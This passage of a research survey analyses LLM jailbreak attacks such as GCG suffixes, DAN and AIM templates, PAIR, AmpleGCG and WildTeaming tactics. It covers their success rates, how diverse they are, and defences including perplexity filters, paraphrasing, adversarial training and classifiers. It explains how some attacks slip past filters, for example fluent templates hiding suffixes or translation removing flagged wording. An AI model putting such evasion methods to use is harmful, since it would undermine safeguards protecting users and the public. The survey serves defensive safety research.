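Dang and colleagues also chose both a template and a suffix attack as baselines. Two of their seven test attacks are GCG and AIM, the role-play template from JailbreakChat that Wei and colleagues had tested in 2023. A third, ReNeLLM, rewrites the request and nests it in another task. Even without an added defence, the models stopped very different shares of these attacks:

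| Model | AIM stopped | GCG stopped | ReNeLLM stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 60% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6% | 90% | 27% |
| Gemma3-4B | 0% | 96% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 69% |

Whether a familiar attack is still a useful baseline depends on the model. Qwen3.5-9B already stops every AIM and GCG attack, so testing a defence against them cannot show whether it helps. The model does not stop every ReNeLLM attack, so a defence could still improve that result. Gemma3-4B stopped none of the AIM attacks, although Claude v1.3 had refused all of Wei and colleagues' AIM prompts in 2023.

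In the most recent of these surveys, Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models. They left out the original attacks, GCG and DAN, but still tested methods derived from templates and suffixes, including GPTFuzzer and the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues.

### Why researchers and users chose them

Templates require very little of an attacker. Lu and colleagues mention that the request is easy to fill in, and Xu and colleagues that such attacks need no gradients. Users may have adopted templates for these reasons, but this is an inference, since neither group asked them.

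Later measurements confirm that attacks with fixed formats use few tokens. On Llama-3-8B, Xu and colleagues found that CodeAttacker consumed an average of 889 tokens, PAIR 74,162, and Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack 444,005. These figures don't include the time people spent designing each attack.

GCG appealed to researchers for other reasons. Gradients give a search detailed feedback, which is how Xu and colleagues explain the success of the whole log-probability class. Their table lists public code for all nine methods from 2023, so GCG's public code can't explain why it stood out. AdvBench was a more distinctive advantage, because it let other researchers test new methods on the same requests.

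A third advantage was a quick way to score replies. Lu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues all credit Zou and colleagues with judging success by searching replies for refusal phrases such as "I am sorry". Zou and colleagues sometimes also needed human judgement, but later researchers could reuse the phrase search without reading the replies.

Timing probably helped too. Lin and colleagues chart 33 papers on attacks, defences and related topics for the first seven months of 2023 and 104 for the last three. GCG, with its requests and scoring, was therefore available just before most of these researchers needed something to compare their work with. No survey tested this explanation, but it would explain why a single method was so visible despite making up so little of the published list.

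Both kinds of attack also suit controlled comparisons, because researchers can keep the request the same, add or remove the extra text, and measure the difference. They can then try the same text on another model or against a defence. Encoded attacks are harder to compare fairly, and Lu and colleagues left them out of their tests because not every model can read the encodings.

Xu and colleagues' measurements of consistency point the same way. They made ten prompts with each attack for each of 12 questions and calculated the standard deviation of the outcomes. CodeAttacker averaged 0.06, compared with 0.31 for PAIR and 0.44 for ReNeLLM, whose prompts change more from one attempt to the next. But a low value shows only that the outcome was predictable, since an attack that failed every time would score zero.

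### What success rates left out

Researchers calculate an attack success rate the same way whether or not the prompts share a template or suffix, so the rate doesn't show how many successes a developer could prevent by blocking one template. Suppose one team puts 100 requests into the same template and gets 80 harmful answers, while another writes 100 prompts based on many different ideas and also gets 80. Both report an attack success rate of 80%. If the developer then blocks the template, the first team's rate may fall to zero, while the second team may lose only a few successes.

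Xu and colleagues report that 20 of 28 earlier works judged attacks by success rate alone. That count may be slightly too high, because the marks in their table add up to 18, but 18 is still almost two thirds. Only three of the 28, including the GCG paper, covered transfer between models, and none covered how consistently attacks succeeded across repeated attempts. Researchers could therefore add many near-copies of an attack to a test set without the usual results showing it.

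A measured success rate can be close to the true rate even when most of the replies counted as successes are failures. Lu and colleagues tested a phrase search on replies to TAP. It recognised 34.78% of the real successes and wrongly counted 21.92% of the failures as successes. These percentages fit 23 successes and 73 failures, which add up to the 96 requests in their dataset. If those counts are right, the search found 8 real successes and added 16 false ones, giving a success rate of 25% when the true rate was 24%. Two thirds of the replies it counted as successes were failures, which would mislead anyone using the results to study which prompts work.

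Averages across models also hide where an attack works. Xu and colleagues measure this with a concentration index, borrowed from a measure of how far a few firms control a market. If αᵢ is an attack's success rate on model i, then

concentration = Σᵢ (αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ)²

With ten models, the index is 0.1 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 57.65%, but it succeeded more than 90% of the time on six models and at most 5% on the other four, for an index of 0.16. CodeAttacker had a similar average, 54.57%, but its success rate was between 28% and 80% on every model, for an index of 0.11.

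Concentration is one of seven attack measures that Xu and colleagues propose. The others are the success rate, its consistency, two measures of transfer, the resources the attack requires, and how much successful and failed prompts differ inside the model. None of the seven measures how much an attack's prompts resemble one another, so a hundred near-copies of one prompt could get the same seven scores as a hundred prompts based on different ideas.

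## How varied these attacks are

A hundred prompts can be worded differently and still use the same trick. Surface diversity is how much the wording of attacks differs, while strategy diversity is how many different ways they try to persuade or confuse the model. Two prompts that put requests about paper cranes and sourdough into the same role-play template have little surface diversity. Writing a new role-play for each request increases the surface diversity but still uses only one strategy. Asking about the cranes through a role-play and the sourdough through a programming exercise uses two strategies.

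### Shared words

The simplest measure of similarity in wording is Jaccard similarity, the number of words that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of words in the two prompts. Suppose two prompts share a 100-word template and contain different ten-word requests, with no word repeated. They share 100 of 120 words, so their similarity is about 0.83, regardless of what the requests are about. If two 15-token requests share a 20-token suffix, the prompts have 20 of 50 tokens in common, and their similarity is 0.4.

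The attacker reused all of the added text in both pairs. The suffix pair scores lower only because a suffix is short compared with the request. Word overlap can make a set of suffix attacks look more varied than a set of template attacks, even when each set repeats a single attack. Two different suffixes after the same request would score even lower (15 shared tokens out of 55, or 0.27), even if the same search had produced both.

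Unlike Jaccard similarity, Levenshtein similarity depends on the order of words and how often each one occurs. It equals 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. The template pair differs by ten substitutions in 110 words and scores 0.91, while the suffix pair differs by 15 in 35 tokens and scores 0.57.

Self-BLEU measures how much the prompts in a collection overlap. For each prompt, it calculates the share of short word sequences (usually one to four words long) that also occur in the other prompts, then averages the results. A score near 1 means that the prompts mostly repeat one another, as they do when they all come from a single long template. Paraphrasing the template for each request lowers the score even though the attack strategy stays the same.

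### Why embeddings follow the subject

To compare meaning instead of wording, researchers use a model that converts a whole text into one vector, also called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

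A jailbreak prompt's meaning depends partly on what it requests, which reveals nothing about its tactic. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured an average similarity of 0.649 between prompts with the same request but different strategies, and 0.347 between prompts with the same strategy but different requests. A collection that applies one tactic to many subjects, such as car theft and tax fraud, may therefore appear diverse.

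Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI encountered this problem when they trained a model to write attacks. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, they report that their attacker did well on traditional diversity measures but often relied on a small set of tactics, which they compare with the narrow set of suffixes that gradient-based attacks find. The observation was qualitative, but it led them to design a measure of style and tactics. Like Song and colleagues, they remove the part of each embedding that reflects the request before comparing what is left.

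A long fixed template has the opposite effect on embeddings. It contains many more words than the request, so the embedding mostly reflects the template and hardly changes when the subject of the request does. Embedding distance is therefore good at detecting a template that attackers reuse word for word, but can miss a tactic that they reword each time.

### An experiment with 20 templates and 22 requests

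Kim and colleagues used embeddings to measure how much prompts from the same template vary. Besides their 440 prompts from fixed templates (20 templates with 22 requests each), they made another 440 by having GPT-4o weave the same requests into 20 other templates, changing the text in several places. An encoder called DeBERTaV3-base converted every prompt into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers calculated how widely the 22 vectors from each template were spread, then averaged the results over the templates:

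| Measure of spread within a template | Fixed templates | Woven templates |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine variance | 0.00096 | 0.00548 |
| Variance in ordinary distance | 0.00092 | 0.00523 |
| Variance along the main axis relative to the rest | 0.224 | 0.342 |
| Logarithm of the volume occupied | −5304.28 | −5301.39 |

The cosine variance was nearly six times as high for the woven templates. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.00296 to 0.00636, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

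The figure for fixed templates is low partly because of how the researchers built the prompts. Only the text in the slot changes, and in a long template that is a small part of the prompt. Weaving lets the request change words elsewhere too. The experiment therefore largely measures how much of the text changes with the request. It doesn't show that the woven prompts contain more strategies, since Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep each template's structure.

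In their own quality checks, how much weaving changed the templates depended on the measure. The woven prompts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.88 to the original templates, which means the wording barely changed, but the similarity was only 0.57 when measured with a sentence encoder's embeddings.

The four measures provide less independent support than they appear to. The two variances are almost equal in each column and seem to capture nearly the same thing. The volume measure is harder to interpret. Because 22 vectors can't fill a space of 768 dimensions, their volume is zero, and its logarithm is finite only if the calculation adds a small constant. A constant of 0.001 in every dimension would by itself give 768 × ln 0.001, or about −5305.2, very close to both reported values. The higher figure for the main axis means more of the variation lies in one direction. Kim and colleagues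 interpret this as richer structure, but it could also mean that the prompts vary mainly in one respect.

Differences in length or style may also explain part of the gap, because the fixed templates came from Liu and colleagues' collection while the woven ones came from Reddit and two newer datasets. The researchers used only one encoder for the variances, and another might give a different ratio because encoders differ in how closely they pack texts together.

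Weaving also made some requests harder to recognise. Asked which of the 22 requests a woven prompt contained, GPT-4o was right 86.59% of the time. Some of the extra variation may therefore come from woven prompts that had drifted from the original request.

### Rating attacks by their number of variants

Xu and colleagues rate the diversity of each of their 34 attacks by how many variants it produces for a single harmful request. Fewer than ten counts as low, 10 to 100 as medium and more than 100 as high. A high rating also requires broad variation in wording, syntax and "attack logic". By class, the ratings are:

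| Class | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Strategy | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Model-driven | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Multi-round | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Flaw | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Template | 0 | 1 | 0 |

GCG and DAN have low variety ratings, and PAIR and TAP have high ones. This fits their normal use. For each request, GCG keeps one suffix and DAN gives one prompt, while PAIR and TAP rewrite the prompt until an attempt succeeds. All ten attacks with high ratings are either model-driven or spread over a conversation.

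Every level of the rating depends on the number of variants, but the highest also depends on how much they differ in strategy. An attack like AmpleGCG, which produces hundreds of strings with a single trick, therefore doesn't fit any of the three descriptions. Xu and colleagues rate it low.

### Hundreds of suffixes for one request

AmpleGCG is a language model that writes adversarial suffixes. Liao and Sun (2024) developed it after noticing how many working suffixes GCG discards by keeping only the one with the lowest loss. When they saved and tested every candidate, they found an average of about 12,000 successful suffixes per broken request on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 46,000 on Vicuna-7B. In a trial with 30 requests, testing all the candidates instead of only the final one raised the share of requests broken on Llama 2 from 20% to 77%.

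Most of these suffixes were close copies, since any two candidates from the same step of GCG differ in at most two tokens. GCG's rating is low because it keeps only one suffix, but saving the rest adds less variety than one would expect from the numbers.

Liao and Sun trained AmpleGCG by fine-tuning a Llama 2 base model on successful suffixes they had collected for 318 AdvBench requests. It can write 200 suffixes for a new request in about four seconds. In a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 new requests, an average of about 11 of the 200 suffixes (5.5%) worked per request. At least one worked for 99% of the requests, but this high rate depended on having many attempts.

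Whether this is low diversity depends on what counts as a variant. Counting every suffix gives 200, well above the threshold for a high rating, while counting only successful ones gives 11, just enough for a medium rating. The number of successes also depends on the judge. When Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, required two automatic judges to agree, AmpleGCG's average fell to 6.95 successful suffixes out of 200, which is below ten. Their own version of the generator, trained on about 100 times as many suffixes selected with a stricter classifier, averaged 10.34.

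Liao and Sun measured diversity by the average edit distance between suffixes, which was about 70 for AmpleGCG's 200 suffixes, 51 for candidates from a universal GCG run and 28 for candidates from GCG runs on single requests. None of AmpleGCG's suffixes matched any of the roughly 192,000 they had saved from the single-request runs. But AmpleGCG's sampling method penalises repetition, which increases the distances by design. Edit distance is also high for any set of unrelated strings, including random ones, so it can't show whether the suffixes work in different ways.

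Interpretability research on GCG suggests that many different suffixes act on the model through the same few chat-format tokens. AmpleGCG was trained on GCG's suffixes, so its own probably work the same way, though neither paper tests this. The low rating is reasonable as a judgement of how varied the strategies are, but wrong as a count of variants.

Surface diversity can still help an attacker who can keep trying. Liao and Sun trained another version of AmpleGCG on suffixes optimised against Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested it on closed models with 50 requests. Within 200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 92% of the requests against the latest GPT-3.5 at the time, compared with 12% for a single universal suffix from GCG. Against a June 2023 version of GPT-4, AmpleGCG succeeded on only 6%. Kumar and colleagues raised this to 12% with AmpleGCG-Plus, and reached 18% against the May 2024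 version of GPT-4o. These results are for models that are now at least two years old.

Kumar and colleagues also tested their generator on Llama 2 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to divert the internal activations associated with harmful output. With 200 suffixes per request, the generator succeeded on 10 of AdvBench's 520 requests, using 65 different suffixes, 43 of which did not appear in its training data. The researchers call these 43 new vulnerabilities, but the experiment shows only that the strings were new, since they could all exploit the same weakness.

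### Counting the tactics in users' prompts

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) measures strategy diversity more directly by counting tactics in conversations between real users and chatbots. It starts with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two public chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and keeps the 16,854 prompts that drew a harmful response from a model with light safety training.

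After reading about 200 of these prompts, they listed 35 tactics, such as giving the model a personality or telling it to continue past an expected refusal. GPT-4 then labelled every prompt with the tactics it contained, and wrote definitions for any that were not on the list. Finally, a program used embeddings to group similar definitions into clusters. The researchers did the same for several existing sets of attacks:

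| Source | Prompts | Tactics found | Distinct clusters | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chat logs | 16,854 | 105,438 | 5,688 | 6.26 |
| Shen and colleagues' templates | 666 | 4,378 | 510 | 6.57 |
| Templates from the TrustLLM benchmark | 1,400 | 4,531 | 280 | 3.24 |
| PAIR | 400 | 1,854 | 162 | 4.64 |
| TAP | 398 | 1,861 | 149 | 4.68 |

A larger sample usually contains more distinct tactics, so the total for the chat logs is not directly comparable with the others. But sample size can't explain why Shen and colleagues' human-written prompts contained so many more tactics than PAIR's. Even if PAIR's count rose in proportion to the number of prompts, 666 PAIR prompts would contain only about 270 clusters, compared with 510 in theirs.

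This seems to contradict the ratings by Xu and colleagues, who put DAN in the lowest category and PAIR in the highest, only because the two studies measure different things. Xu and colleagues consider what one method yields for one request, and a single DAN template yields a single prompt. Shen and colleagues collected templates by hundreds of people. An attacker who reuses one template gets little variety, but the collection is varied because its templates came from people with many different ideas.

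The TrustLLM prompts fit this explanation. The set has more than twice as many prompts as Shen and colleagues' set, but only slightly more than half as many clusters. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes the TrustLLM prompts as simple templated jailbreaks, which would explain the low count.

### How many tactics are there?

The count of 5,688 depends heavily on how finely one divides tactics. Liu and colleagues found ten patterns in 78 templates, and the researchers who read 200 prompts from the chat logs listed 35. The count reached the thousands only when GPT-4 wrote the definitions and a program grouped them at a similarity threshold of 0.75. A looser threshold would merge more of them. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), which describes the dataset that came out of this project, reports over 13,000 tactics in it.

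The two chat logs also overlap surprisingly little. LMSYS-Chat-1M alone yielded 2,526 clusters and WildChat alone yielded 3,903. These add up to 6,429, only 741 more than the two logs yielded together. If the program grouped the tactics the same way each time, about seven out of eight clusters appeared in only one log. Users may have been that inventive, but the program may also have put the same idea into separate clusters because GPT-4 described it differently.

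Some of the 35 tactics, such as asking politely and adding instructions about style, are hardly tactics. A user who asks for a long story with plenty of dialogue may simply want one. The researchers did not test whether each tactic contributed to the harmful response, and they note that nobody had instructed these users to jailbreak the model. The count therefore measures the variety in what people wrote, not the number of separate ways to defeat a model.

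Even so, the comparison between sources is more reliable than the total, because the same procedure produced all the counts. If it tends to split ideas too finely, that should affect every count, though perhaps not equally.

### When the measures disagree

The researchers also turned the tactics into an attack, called WildTeaming. It picks several tactics at random and has a model rewrite the request with them. They compared it with PAIR and AutoDAN on 159 HarmBench requests, using both embeddings and counts of tactics. On Vicuna-7B, the results were:

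| Method | Similarity among attacks on the same request | Similarity among all successful attacks | Tactic clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 0.722 | 0.527 | 55 |
| PAIR | 0.790 | 0.530 | 27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.972 | 0.969 | 36 |

WildTeaming and PAIR are almost equally diverse when measured by similarity across all successful attacks, but WildTeaming used twice as many tactics. For both methods, attacks for different requests are much less similar than attacks for the same request, as one would expect if the subject strongly affects embeddings.

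AutoDAN's prompts are nearly identical whatever the request, yet they contain more tactics than PAIR's. AutoDAN starts from human-written templates, a single one of which can combine several tactics, and repeating that template hundreds of times repeats them all. A high count of tactics can therefore come from a few elaborate prompts, so it doesn't show how evenly the tactics are spread over the collection.

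Another of the study's measures asks how often a method can find several different successful attacks on the same request. If ASR@i is the share of requests for which it finds at least i different ones in 30 attempts, the score is the average for i from 1 to 5:

score = (ASR@1 + ASR@2 + ASR@3 + ASR@4 + ASR@5) / 5

Two attacks count as different if their embeddings have a similarity below 0.75. A method that finds only one distinct attack for every request would score 20%. AutoDAN scored 19.4% on Vicuna, although its ordinary success rate was 89.3%. PAIR scored 59.5% and WildTeaming 88.1%, yet the ordinary success rates of all three methods were within five percentage points of one another.

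The measure favors WildTeaming, which chooses new tactics for each attempt. It also relies on embeddings, so it may count a paraphrase as a different attack even when the tactic is the same. But it only compares attacks on the same request, so a change of subject does not count as diversity.

### Invention and reuse

The evidence that attacks vary little is strongest where attackers or researchers put many requests into the same text. It is much weaker for human-written jailbreaks as a whole, since both the chat logs and Shen and colleagues' collection contain a wide range of ideas. It is harder to establish how often real attackers reuse a popular template. Piet and colleagues tested their detectors on a stream of attacks with a great deal of reuse, but they simulated that stream from votes on JailbreakChat. In their model, novice users favour templates with many votes, while experienced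 users follow the latest ones. This is a plausible account of how people choose from a public list, but it isn't based on observing their choices. Unlike the chat logs, the simulation also leaves out prompts that people never posted publicly.

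## Defence experiments and what a defender can memorise

If the same text recurs in thousands of attacks, a developer can block it without solving the harder problem of recognising harmful requests. A defence built around known attacks may detect any of four things:

| What the defence detects | Example | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| An exact string | A list of known suffixes | The same suffix with one token changed |
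| A statistical trace | High perplexity | An attack in fluent prose |
| A family of examples | DAN and its variants | An attack built on a different idea |
| The harmful request | Any request for help with fraud | A request whose meaning is hard to recover |

Only a defence that detects the request itself should keep working when an attacker writes a new wrapper. The other three memorise attacks. They rely on features that known attacks share but that have no necessary connection with harm. The safeguard that OpenAI apparently added to GPT-3.5 in late 2023 also memorised attacks, since the model refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request was inside a familiar template.

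A low attack success rate does not show which of the four a defence has learned, because any of them can stop the attacks the defence was built for. Researchers can tell them apart only by testing the defence against other kinds of attack, or against attacks designed to beat it.

### Perplexity filters

The tokens of a GCG suffix seldom follow naturally from one another, so a language model assigns them low probabilities. Perplexity turns those probabilities into one number for a text of n tokens:

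perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A text in which every token has a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a request has 15 ordinary tokens whose log probabilities average −3. Its perplexity is exp(3), or about 20. Adding 20 suffix tokens that average −9 lowers the overall average to −225/35, or about −6.4, and raises the perplexity to about 620. If the attacker instead puts the request into a template of 300 fluent tokens that also average −3, the perplexity stays at about 20, so a perplexity filter would not flag it.

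A long template can also hide a suffix, because the formula averages over the whole prompt. The template, request and suffix together have a perplexity of only about 29. A windowed filter avoids this by calculating perplexity over short stretches of the prompt and blocking the prompt if any stretch scores too high. A stretch of ten suffix tokens alone would score about 8,100.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the ordinary and windowed perplexity filters on GCG suffixes, using five open models to calculate perplexity. At most 1% of the prompts with suffixes passed the ordinary filter, and none passed the windowed one. The researchers had set each threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so every plain harmful request passed by design. The filter was meant to catch suffixes,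 and refusing harmful requests was left to the model, so the filter's near-perfect score doesn't measure whether it can recognise harm.

The filters also flagged harmless prompts. The ordinary filter flagged an average of 6.3% of instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday tasks, and the windowed filter flagged an average of 8.9%. When Guanaco calculated the perplexity, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting so many harmless prompts untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence.

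Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and searches for suffixes that both jailbreak the model and have low perplexity. GCG did badly at this combined task. The best variant succeeded on 52% of requests with no filter in place, and 32% of its prompts passed the windowed filter, but a prompt must do both to work against a filtered model. They attributed the filter's resilience to the weakness of the optimisers available in 2023 and left open whether it would last. *Claudini* shows that optimisers have improved since then.

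A later comparison suggests the perplexity filter is less reliable, even against suffixes. In *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025) calculated perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Their filter caught between 33% and 79% of GCG attacks, depending on which model the attack targeted, and at most 10% of attacks by PAIR, which writes in ordinary language. It also caught 95% of requests encoded in Base64. The filter therefore detects unusual text of any kind, and the share of suffixes it catches depends on the threshold and the model used to calculate perplexity.

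### Paraphrasing the prompt

Instead of detecting a suffix, a defender can try to destroy it. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before the target model read it. A suffix works through its exact tokens, which a paraphrase usually drops. The attack success rates were:

| Model | Request with suffix | The same, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
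| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing brought attack success rates on Vicuna and Guanaco back to roughly what they were for harmful requests without a suffix. Once the suffix was gone, whether a model answered depended on its own safety training. Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions, answered almost every harmful request even without a suffix, so paraphrasing made little difference. Its small improvement came from GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

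Unlike suffixes, templates may work better after rewriting, because their meaning survives. When Shen and colleagues translated well-known templates into Chinese and back, the new versions worked better on GPT-3.5 in late 2023 than the originals, apparently because translation had removed the wording that OpenAI's safeguard relied on. A paraphraser placed in front of such a safeguard could therefore stop suffixes but help old templates get past it.

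Paraphrasing also worsened answers to ordinary requests. Scores on AlpacaEval fell by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and the target model then received the answer as its prompt. Jain and colleagues also showed that an attacker with a paraphraser's weights could make it reproduce an adversarial string word for word. They expected this to be much harder when the paraphraser is secret.

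A milder version keeps the words but splits them into smaller tokens than usual, such as "study" and "ing" instead of "studying". At the best setting, this reduced GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. It also raised the success rate of harmful requests without a suffix from 6% to 11% on Vicuna. Safety training had taught the model to refuse requests in their usual tokens, and some of that training didn't carry over when the same words were split differently.

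### Training the model on attacks

A developer can also train the model to refuse known attacks. Generating GCG suffixes for training was too slow for Jain and colleagues, since a single attack could take hours. They instead used harmful prompts that people had written during earlier safety testing, and paired them with refusals in a fifth of the training examples. After this training, GCG still succeeded on 95% to 96% of requests.

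The experiment is too weak to show that training on human-written attacks gives no protection against suffixes, because the training barely taught the models to refuse anything. Even without a suffix, they answered between 89% and 94% of harmful requests, compared with 95% for a model trained without the refusals.

In 2024, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, who created HarmBench, introduced R2D2, a faster way to train on GCG suffixes. It keeps a pool of suffixes and continues optimising them as the model changes, rather than starting each search from scratch. Training makes the affirmative opening less likely and a refusal more likely, and includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Because the suffixes keep changing, memorising particular strings would not help the model much.

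They applied R2D2 to a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on many attacks that it had not trained on. GCG suffixes succeeded on only about 6% of requests, compared with about a third for Llama-2-7B-Chat. But PAIR and TAP, which use another model to write fluent prompts, succeeded on about 48% and 61%, compared with about 9% each for Llama 2.

R2D2 probably did not cause the second weakness, because its starting model had far less safety training than Llama 2. But the comparison shows that a model can strongly resist one family of attacks without resisting another. The model had learned something more general about suffixes than a list of strings, but it had not learned to recognise the harmful request whatever its form.

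### Learning from a few examples

If defences mostly learn families, a developer might try to update them quickly for each new family. Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed this in *Rapid Response* in 2024. Once the developer has seen an example of a new jailbreak, a language model generates many similar ones, and the developer uses them to update the defence. The most effective version used these examples to train a classifier that screens prompts.

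With one example of each attack strategy, this classifier reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. On a separate set of unfamiliar variants, the factor was more than 15. If half of all attacks had succeeded before, these reductions would leave success rates of about 0.2% and 3.3%. The classifier generalised beyond its examples, but much less well to the unfamiliar variants. Those variants were still related to strategies it had seen, so the second factor doesn't predict how well it would do against an entirely new idea.

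The approach also depends on the developer finding that first example. When people share a template only in private groups, this can take months.

Leng and colleagues built a defence that updates itself without retraining. It keeps a store of activations from earlier attacks and harmless prompts. When a new prompt arrives, the system finds the most similar activations of each kind, averages them, and labels the prompt by whichever average is closer. In a second stage, GPT-4o mini drafts a reply and another copy judges whether the reply is appropriate, taking the first label into account. The system then adds the result to its store.

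The researchers also ran each stage alone. The table shows what share of attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model each version detected. DrAttack splits a request into harmless-looking parts. The last row contains requests translated into Zulu.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Memory alone | Reply check alone | Memory and reply check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 79% | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
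| PAIR | 10% | 72% | 57% | 76% |
| DrAttack | 0% | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Base64 | 95% | 0% | 88% | 60% |
| Zulu | 0% | 3% | 16% | 19% |

The memory did best on AutoDAN, whose prompts are nearly identical from one request to the next. It also caught three quarters of GCG attacks, although their suffixes differ, which fits the evidence that many suffixes change a model's activations in the same way. It was useless against Base64 and Zulu attacks. They are just as repetitive in form, but their activations must have been closer to those of the stored harmless prompts.

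A wrong answer from the memory can also make the whole system worse. On its own, the reply check caught 88% of Base64 attacks and 75% of DrAttack attacks, but these rates fell to 60% and 65% when it was combined with the memory. The memory's wrong labels probably skewed the reply check's decisions.

The paper's abstract reports 98% detection accuracy, but in its main results, accuracy averaged over the six attacks ranges from about 70% on Llama 2 to 93% on Mistral-7B. The system improves as it sees more attacks and stops improving when the store is frozen, as one would expect of a memory. The first attack of each new kind is therefore the hardest to catch.

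### The same request in an unfamiliar template

The most direct test of whether a defence has learned to recognise the harmful request itself is to train it on plain requests and then put similar requests into templates it has never seen. *MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) ran this test on models that customers can fine-tune. In its scenario, a company trains a model to refuse plain harmful requests. An attacker then fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and written in a new template, and queries it using the same template. This attacker can do far more than an ordinary chat user, so the success rates are not comparable with those for jailbreak prompts alone.

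The three templates were simple ones. One asks for an affirmative opening, one sets up a role-play, and one forbids the usual words of refusal. The attack success rates on Llama-2-7B were:

| Defence | Plain request | Affirmative opening | Role-play | No words of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 82.0% | 78.3% | 78.7% |
| Booster | 3.5% | 63.6% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Booster and Llama Guard | 2.6% | 22.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
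| MetaDefense | 1.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Separate classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Booster is an earlier method that trains a model to resist harmful fine-tuning. It failed on at least half of the requests in every new template, although its results on plain requests alone would suggest that it had almost solved the problem. More than a fifth of the attacks still succeeded with the addition of Llama Guard, a separate model from Meta that screens prompts and replies.

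The separate classifier is a second language model with an output layer that labels a request harmful or harmless. It was trained only on plain harmful requests and ordinary instructions, yet it missed fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in each new template. When it was built on Llama-3.2-3B instead, it missed 8.1% in one template. A classifier can therefore learn something about the request that still applies when the template changes, even without any jailbreaks in its training data.

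MetaDefense gets a similar result without a second model. Jiang and Pan trained the model to label each request "harmful" or "harmless" before replying, and to label its own reply the same way at intervals. Most of the protection came from checking the request. With that check alone, attacks succeeded 1.4% to 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.4% to 32.8% when the model checked only its replies.

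The models evidently had the information they needed to recognise a disguised request, but refusal training had not taught them to use it to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues likewise found that a model can represent a request as harmful while its refusal signal is weak. The result also suggests that training a model to name harm may help a defender more than adding examples of refusals.

The test was easy in two respects. All three templates left the request in plain words, and Jiang and Pan did not design them to defeat the defence. The harmless queries were film reviews, news items and school mathematics problems, which look nothing like harmful requests. A shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods would better test whether the classifier recognises harm or only an alarming subject.

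### Old attacks on newer models

Developers have had years to train models on published attacks, and recent defence papers show how unevenly this has worked. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, ran stored attack prompts from public collections on Qwen2.5-72B. They measured success with and without their own defence:

| Stored prompts | No added defence | DoubtProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 5% | 0% |
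| JailbreakChat template | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 7% | 0% |
| DAN-style templates | 42.8% | 24.9% |
| PAIR | 45.1% | 4.9% |
| Adaptive random search | 83% | 0% |

With 100 prompts in each group, the old GCG suffixes had practically no effect on this model, differing from plain requests by only two successes. The JailbreakChat prompts did worse than no jailbreak, much like the familiar templates on GPT-3.5 in late 2023. But DAN-style templates still worked in more than two fifths of attempts. Being old and public is evidently not enough to make a template fail, and the results for this model don't support a general claim that templates work or that they don't.

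DoubtProbe looks for signs of concealment in a prompt. A language model turns the prompt into a structured summary, and a second step rebuilds the prompt from that summary alone. If important content is lost, the system treats the prompt as suspicious. A separate check looks for harmful intent in the original, and the system blocks the prompt if it fails either check. DoubtProbe was weakest against DAN-style templates, probably because coherent prose loses little when rebuilt.

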